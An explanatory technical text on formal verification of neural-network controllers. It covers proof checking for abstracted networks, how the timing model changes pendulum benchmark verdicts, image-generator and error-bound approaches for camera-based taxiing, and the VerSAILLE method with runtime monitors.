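A verifier is a program and may contain mistakes. Szász and colleagues tested verifiers on a network that Zombori and colleagues designed in 2021 to trigger numerical errors in a verifier's optimisation software. Three of the eight configurations with reported results gave the wrong answer. The method a verifier uses can also be wrong, as with the one-sided merge that fails when the inputs are negative.

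When a verifier reports a violation, anyone can check it by running the network on the input the verifier returns. A report that no violation exists is harder to check. The solver Marabou can support one with a proof tree that records how it ruled out each case, and a separate, simpler program can check the tree. However, the number of cases may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so these proofs can become very large.

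*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes proving the property on a smaller network instead. The complete proof has two parts:

- a proof that the abstract network has no violation,
- a proof that if the abstract network has no violation, neither does the original.

Marabou would supply the first part. The second part covers the merging method of Ladner and Althoff, which deletes neurons and adds an interval to the next layer to represent their possible contributions. The checker receives the original network, the query and the abstract network. In each layer, it confirms that the remaining weights are unchanged and that each interval equals the deleted neurons' bounds multiplied by their outgoing weights.

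In the earlier example, deleting the second neuron of the cart's controller gave the abstract controller 0.25·ReLU(x) + [0, 0.25] on [0, 2]. The checker would confirm that ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1 there and that multiplying by 0.25 gives the interval [0, 0.25]. A separate proof that the abstract controller never moves the cart more than 0.75 metres then also applies to the original controller.

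The paper's worked example contains the kind of error that such a checker should catch. Three deleted neurons contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output, but the encoding for Marabou lists their contribution as −0.05 to 0.45. With that interval, the reduced network would output at least 0.25 for every permitted input, although the original network outputs 0.2 when all four inputs are 1.

The proposed procedure first checks the abstract network with any verifier, without producing a proof. It generates the two parts of the proof only after the verifier finds no violation, and it refines the abstraction if either part fails. This avoids generating proofs for abstractions that are too coarse.

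The June 2025 paper gives rules for combining two existing methods, Marabou's proof production and the merging method in the tool CORA. It leaves implementation and evaluation to future work, so it reports no measurements of proof size or checking time. The scheme covers only open-loop queries about the real-number network. A closed-loop proof would need a similar check of the plant calculations, and rounding in the deployed network would remain a separate problem.

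### When the controller acts

The single-pendulum benchmark in the 2026 competition shows how a verdict can depend on the timing model. A motor must turn a rod with a ball at its end towards the upright position. The rod starts 1 to 1.175 radians from upright and may be moving away from it at up to 0.2 radians per second. The controller chooses a new torque every 0.05 seconds. From 0.5 seconds until 1 second, the angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian.

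Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA and JuliaReach each verified this requirement in 4.1 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 0.6 seconds. All three modeled the torque as constant between samples. The fourth tool, immrax, modeled the controller as updating the torque continuously, and it found a violation. In its simulation from the largest starting angle and speed, the rod is still more than 1 radian from upright after half a second.

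Both verdicts can be right because they concern different closed loops. Suppose each step takes one second and the cart rolls at constant speed during the step. If it starts 1 metre from the wall, it moves 0.25 metres and ends the step at 0.75 metres. If the controller instead adjusts the speed continuously, the cart slows down as it approaches the wall, following ẋ = −0.25x, and after one second it is at e^(−0.25), or about 0.779 metres. A requirement to be within 0.76 metres of the wall after one second therefore holds for the first cart but fails for the second.

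The pendulum may behave similarly. A torque held for 0.05 seconds is based on the larger angle at the start of the interval, so it may push the rod harder than a torque that weakens as the rod rises. In other systems, holding an outdated action can cause a violation that continuous control would avoid. The verdict relevant to deployment is the one for the hardware's timing, and digital controllers usually hold each action between updates.

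Sasaki and colleagues name attitude control as another benchmark where the timing model changes the outcome. The pendulum is the clearer example, because their table lists a violation for immrax on attitude control while their text describes a successful verification.

Replacing continuous motion with discrete time steps is another simplification. The competition's discrete-time versions use forward Euler integration, which assumes that the rates of change at the start of a step stay constant until its end. This is exact for the cart that rolls at constant speed, but not for a pendulum, which speeds up or slows down during the step. To extend a proof about the discrete steps to the continuous motion, the verifier has to bound this error and check the states within each step.

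### Controllers that read camera images

Verifying a camera-based controller requires knowing which images the camera can produce in each state. No simple formula describes this set, so Katz and colleagues connected a runway image generator to the controller in the taxiing study described earlier.

The training images came from a flight simulator, with the camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B. Katz and colleagues took 10,000 images along a 200-metre stretch of runway and reduced each to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels. They trained the generator against a second network that learned to distinguish generated images from those in the training set. Because the generator was unsuitable for most verifiers, they trained a simpler ReLU network with four layers of 256 neurons to imitate it.

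The guarantee covers only images that this simpler generator can produce, because the verifier checks the controller's response only to those. Almost no real image exactly matches one of them. An image has 128 pixel values, but the generator has only four inputs (two for the aircraft's state and two for variations in the image), so its images form at most a four-dimensional set within a 128-dimensional space. Even when a real image differs only slightly from a generated one, the controller could respond to it differently.

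Katz and colleagues measured this gap by using a verifier to find, for each training image, the closest image the generator could produce. Changing one pixel from black to white counts as a distance of 1, and they propose reporting the fraction of training images within a chosen distance. Using this measure, they found that a generator they had trained differently was poor. It mostly produced images of the stretches between the painted centre-line dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered the controller's response to the dashes.

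This measure helps in choosing a generator, but it does not complete the proof. A complete proof would require a distance r such that every real image lies within r of a generated image for the same state, and the verifier would have to check every image within r of each generated image. Katz and colleagues leave combining generated images with added noise to future work, and they do not cover other weather conditions or times of day. In their simulations with the original simulator images, the aircraft stayed on the runway from all nine starting positions, which is encouraging but covers only nine runs.

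### Bounding the error in the estimated state

The verifier can avoid modelling images if the controller first estimates the state from the image and then chooses an action from that estimate. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes only that each component of the estimation error stays within a known bound. The error may take the worst permitted value at every moment.

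Suppose the cart's distance sensor can be wrong by up to 10 centimetres. A cart at the wall may measure a distance of 10 centimetres, move forward by 2.5 centimetres and collide with the wall. But it can never go more than 10 centimetres past the wall, because each move is at most half the measured distance and the cart stands still when the measured distance is zero or negative. Engineers could restore safety by making the controller aim for a point 10 centimetres before the wall.

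For more complicated systems, Lin and colleagues compute a value V(x, t) for each state x and time t. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the nearest failure state, with zero or negative values for failure states themselves. V(x, t) is the smallest value of l that the system can reach from x between time t and the end of the horizon, under the worst errors and disturbances. The system is safe when it starts from x at time t if V(x, t) is positive.

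At the end of the horizon, V equals l. The solver works backwards from there in small time steps, setting V(x) to the smaller of l(x) and the value at the state to which the worst permitted error leads. It computes these values at individual grid points rather than for whole cells, so it avoids the jumps within a cell that make a graph of cells imprecise. The values are numerical approximations, so a strict proof also needs a bound on their error.

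Lin and colleagues applied the method to runway taxiing, apparently with the same steering rule as Katz and colleagues. They measured an image-reading network's errors on simulator images and chose bounds that contained a given share of them. An aircraft that started on the centre line and pointed along it was safe for 20 seconds when the bounds covered 99.68 per cent of the observed errors, but not when they covered 99.7 per cent, although other steering gains restored safety. Each calculation took at most two seconds on a graphics processor.

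The coverage of 99.68 per cent applies to individual images, so it does not mean that 99.68 per cent of runs are safe. If the camera took one image per second and each image had an independent 0.32 per cent chance of exceeding the bounds, about 6 per cent of 20-second runs would contain at least one such image. The proof would not apply to those runs, though not all of them would leave the runway.

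The two taxiing studies make different assumptions about perception. The proof by Katz and colleagues covers unlimited time and a wide range of starting positions, but only for generated images. Lin and colleagues cover every image, including ones in unfamiliar lighting, as long as the estimation error stays within their bounds. Those bounds come from simulator tests, so they aren't guaranteed to hold in unfamiliar lighting. The bounds also allow sudden changes in the error that a real camera might never cause, so a safe controller can fail the check.

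Error bounds suit systems whose uncertainty changes in a known way. Lin and colleagues studied a simulated lunar rover that estimates its position from camera images. When its headlights are off, the bound on its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction, and switching them on resets it to zero. The controller is a neural network, so the exact worst case is hard to compute. They used α,β-CROWN to bound the controller's actions over all estimates possible in each state, and treated every action within those bounds as possible. They then derived a rule that switches on the headlights only when the rover is no longer guaranteed to avoid obstacles.

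They also compared the method with NNV 2.0, a tool that follows reachable sets, on a simpler rover problem with one obstacle. NNV's set of possibly unsafe states was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the new method's, and the ratio increased with the time horizon because of the wrapping effect. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 CPU cores, while the new method took 27 seconds on a GPU. These problems have only three state variables, plus time in the headlight study. The grid grows with the number of variables as fast as a uniform grid of cells does.

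### Safety for unlimited time from a proof about the plant

Many reachability proofs cover only a few seconds, but the deployed system may run for much longer. VerSAILLE, the method in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoids this limit by checking the network against an invariant and a condition on actions.

The invariant and the condition to check on the network both come from a control envelope, which is a set of permitted actions for each state. An engineer uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that every controller that stays within the envelope is safe for any number of steps, and this proof supplies the invariant. The ModelPlex procedure then turns the envelope into a formula relating the current state to the next action, and the network must satisfy this formula in every state where the invariant holds. For the cart, the envelope could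 allow any forward move of at most x, which makes x ≥ 0 an invariant and N(x) ≤ x the condition to check.

The method can also cover continuous motion and irregular timing. In the paper's cruise-control example, the car's motion follows differential equations, and the controller may act at any interval up to a maximum T. A proof for this model still holds if the controller sometimes acts early, but a proof for one fixed interval might not.

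Realistic formulas are often nonlinear, such as when a braking distance depends on the square of the speed. Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so the paper adds a procedure called Mosaic. It encloses each nonlinear condition between linear pieces, divides the inputs into regions and sends the linear queries to an existing verifier. When the verifier finds a possible violation, Mosaic identifies the surrounding region in which the network is linear and checks the exact nonlinear formula there. This makes the search complete for ReLU networks and polynomial formulas. Dividing the inputs first also kept the number of queries for an aircraft system to about 19,000, whereas a simple expansion of the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion.

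The main case study examined networks with 270 hidden neurons that advise a pilot to climb or descend, for encounters in which the other aircraft flies level. After a previous advisory of "do not climb" or "do not descend", the new advice was safe throughout the invariant, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The analysis excluded "clear of conflict", the advisory that leaves the pilot free to manoeuvre.

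The networks for the other six previous advisories failed. Mosaic took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network to list all the regions with violations, and found between 5,259 and 49,428 in each. An action outside the envelope isn't necessarily dangerous, since the envelope may be stricter than safety requires, but the paper also gives specific examples of collisions. In one, a pilot who had been told to climb is then told to descend, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. When the other aircraft could climb or descend, a partial search found violations even in the two networks that had passed.

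In a smaller study on cruise control, the tool took 47 to 300 seconds to either prove a network safe or list its violations. Another study examined a network that steers an airship in wind. The airship performed very well in simulation, but the verifier found the controller unsafe in large parts of the input space because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

These proofs still depend on the model of the plant and its environment. The cruise-control proof assumes that the car in front drives at constant speed, so it doesn't apply if that car brakes. Results can also depend on assumptions about people. In the competition's collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot may respond to an advisory with several different accelerations. When the initial vertical speed was 22.5 feet per second in magnitude, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the system if the pilot always chose the middle acceleration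 but found a violation if the pilot chose the worst one.

Engineers can also use the ModelPlex formula while the vehicle is running. Before each action, a monitor checks whether the controller's output satisfies the formula. If it doesn't, the monitor replaces it with a safe action, such as full braking in the cruise-control example. Because it checks the computed action, a correctly working monitor also catches unsafe actions caused by rounding or by a mistake in the network's verification. It may still approve an unsafe action if the measured state or the plant equations are wrong by more than the proof allows.
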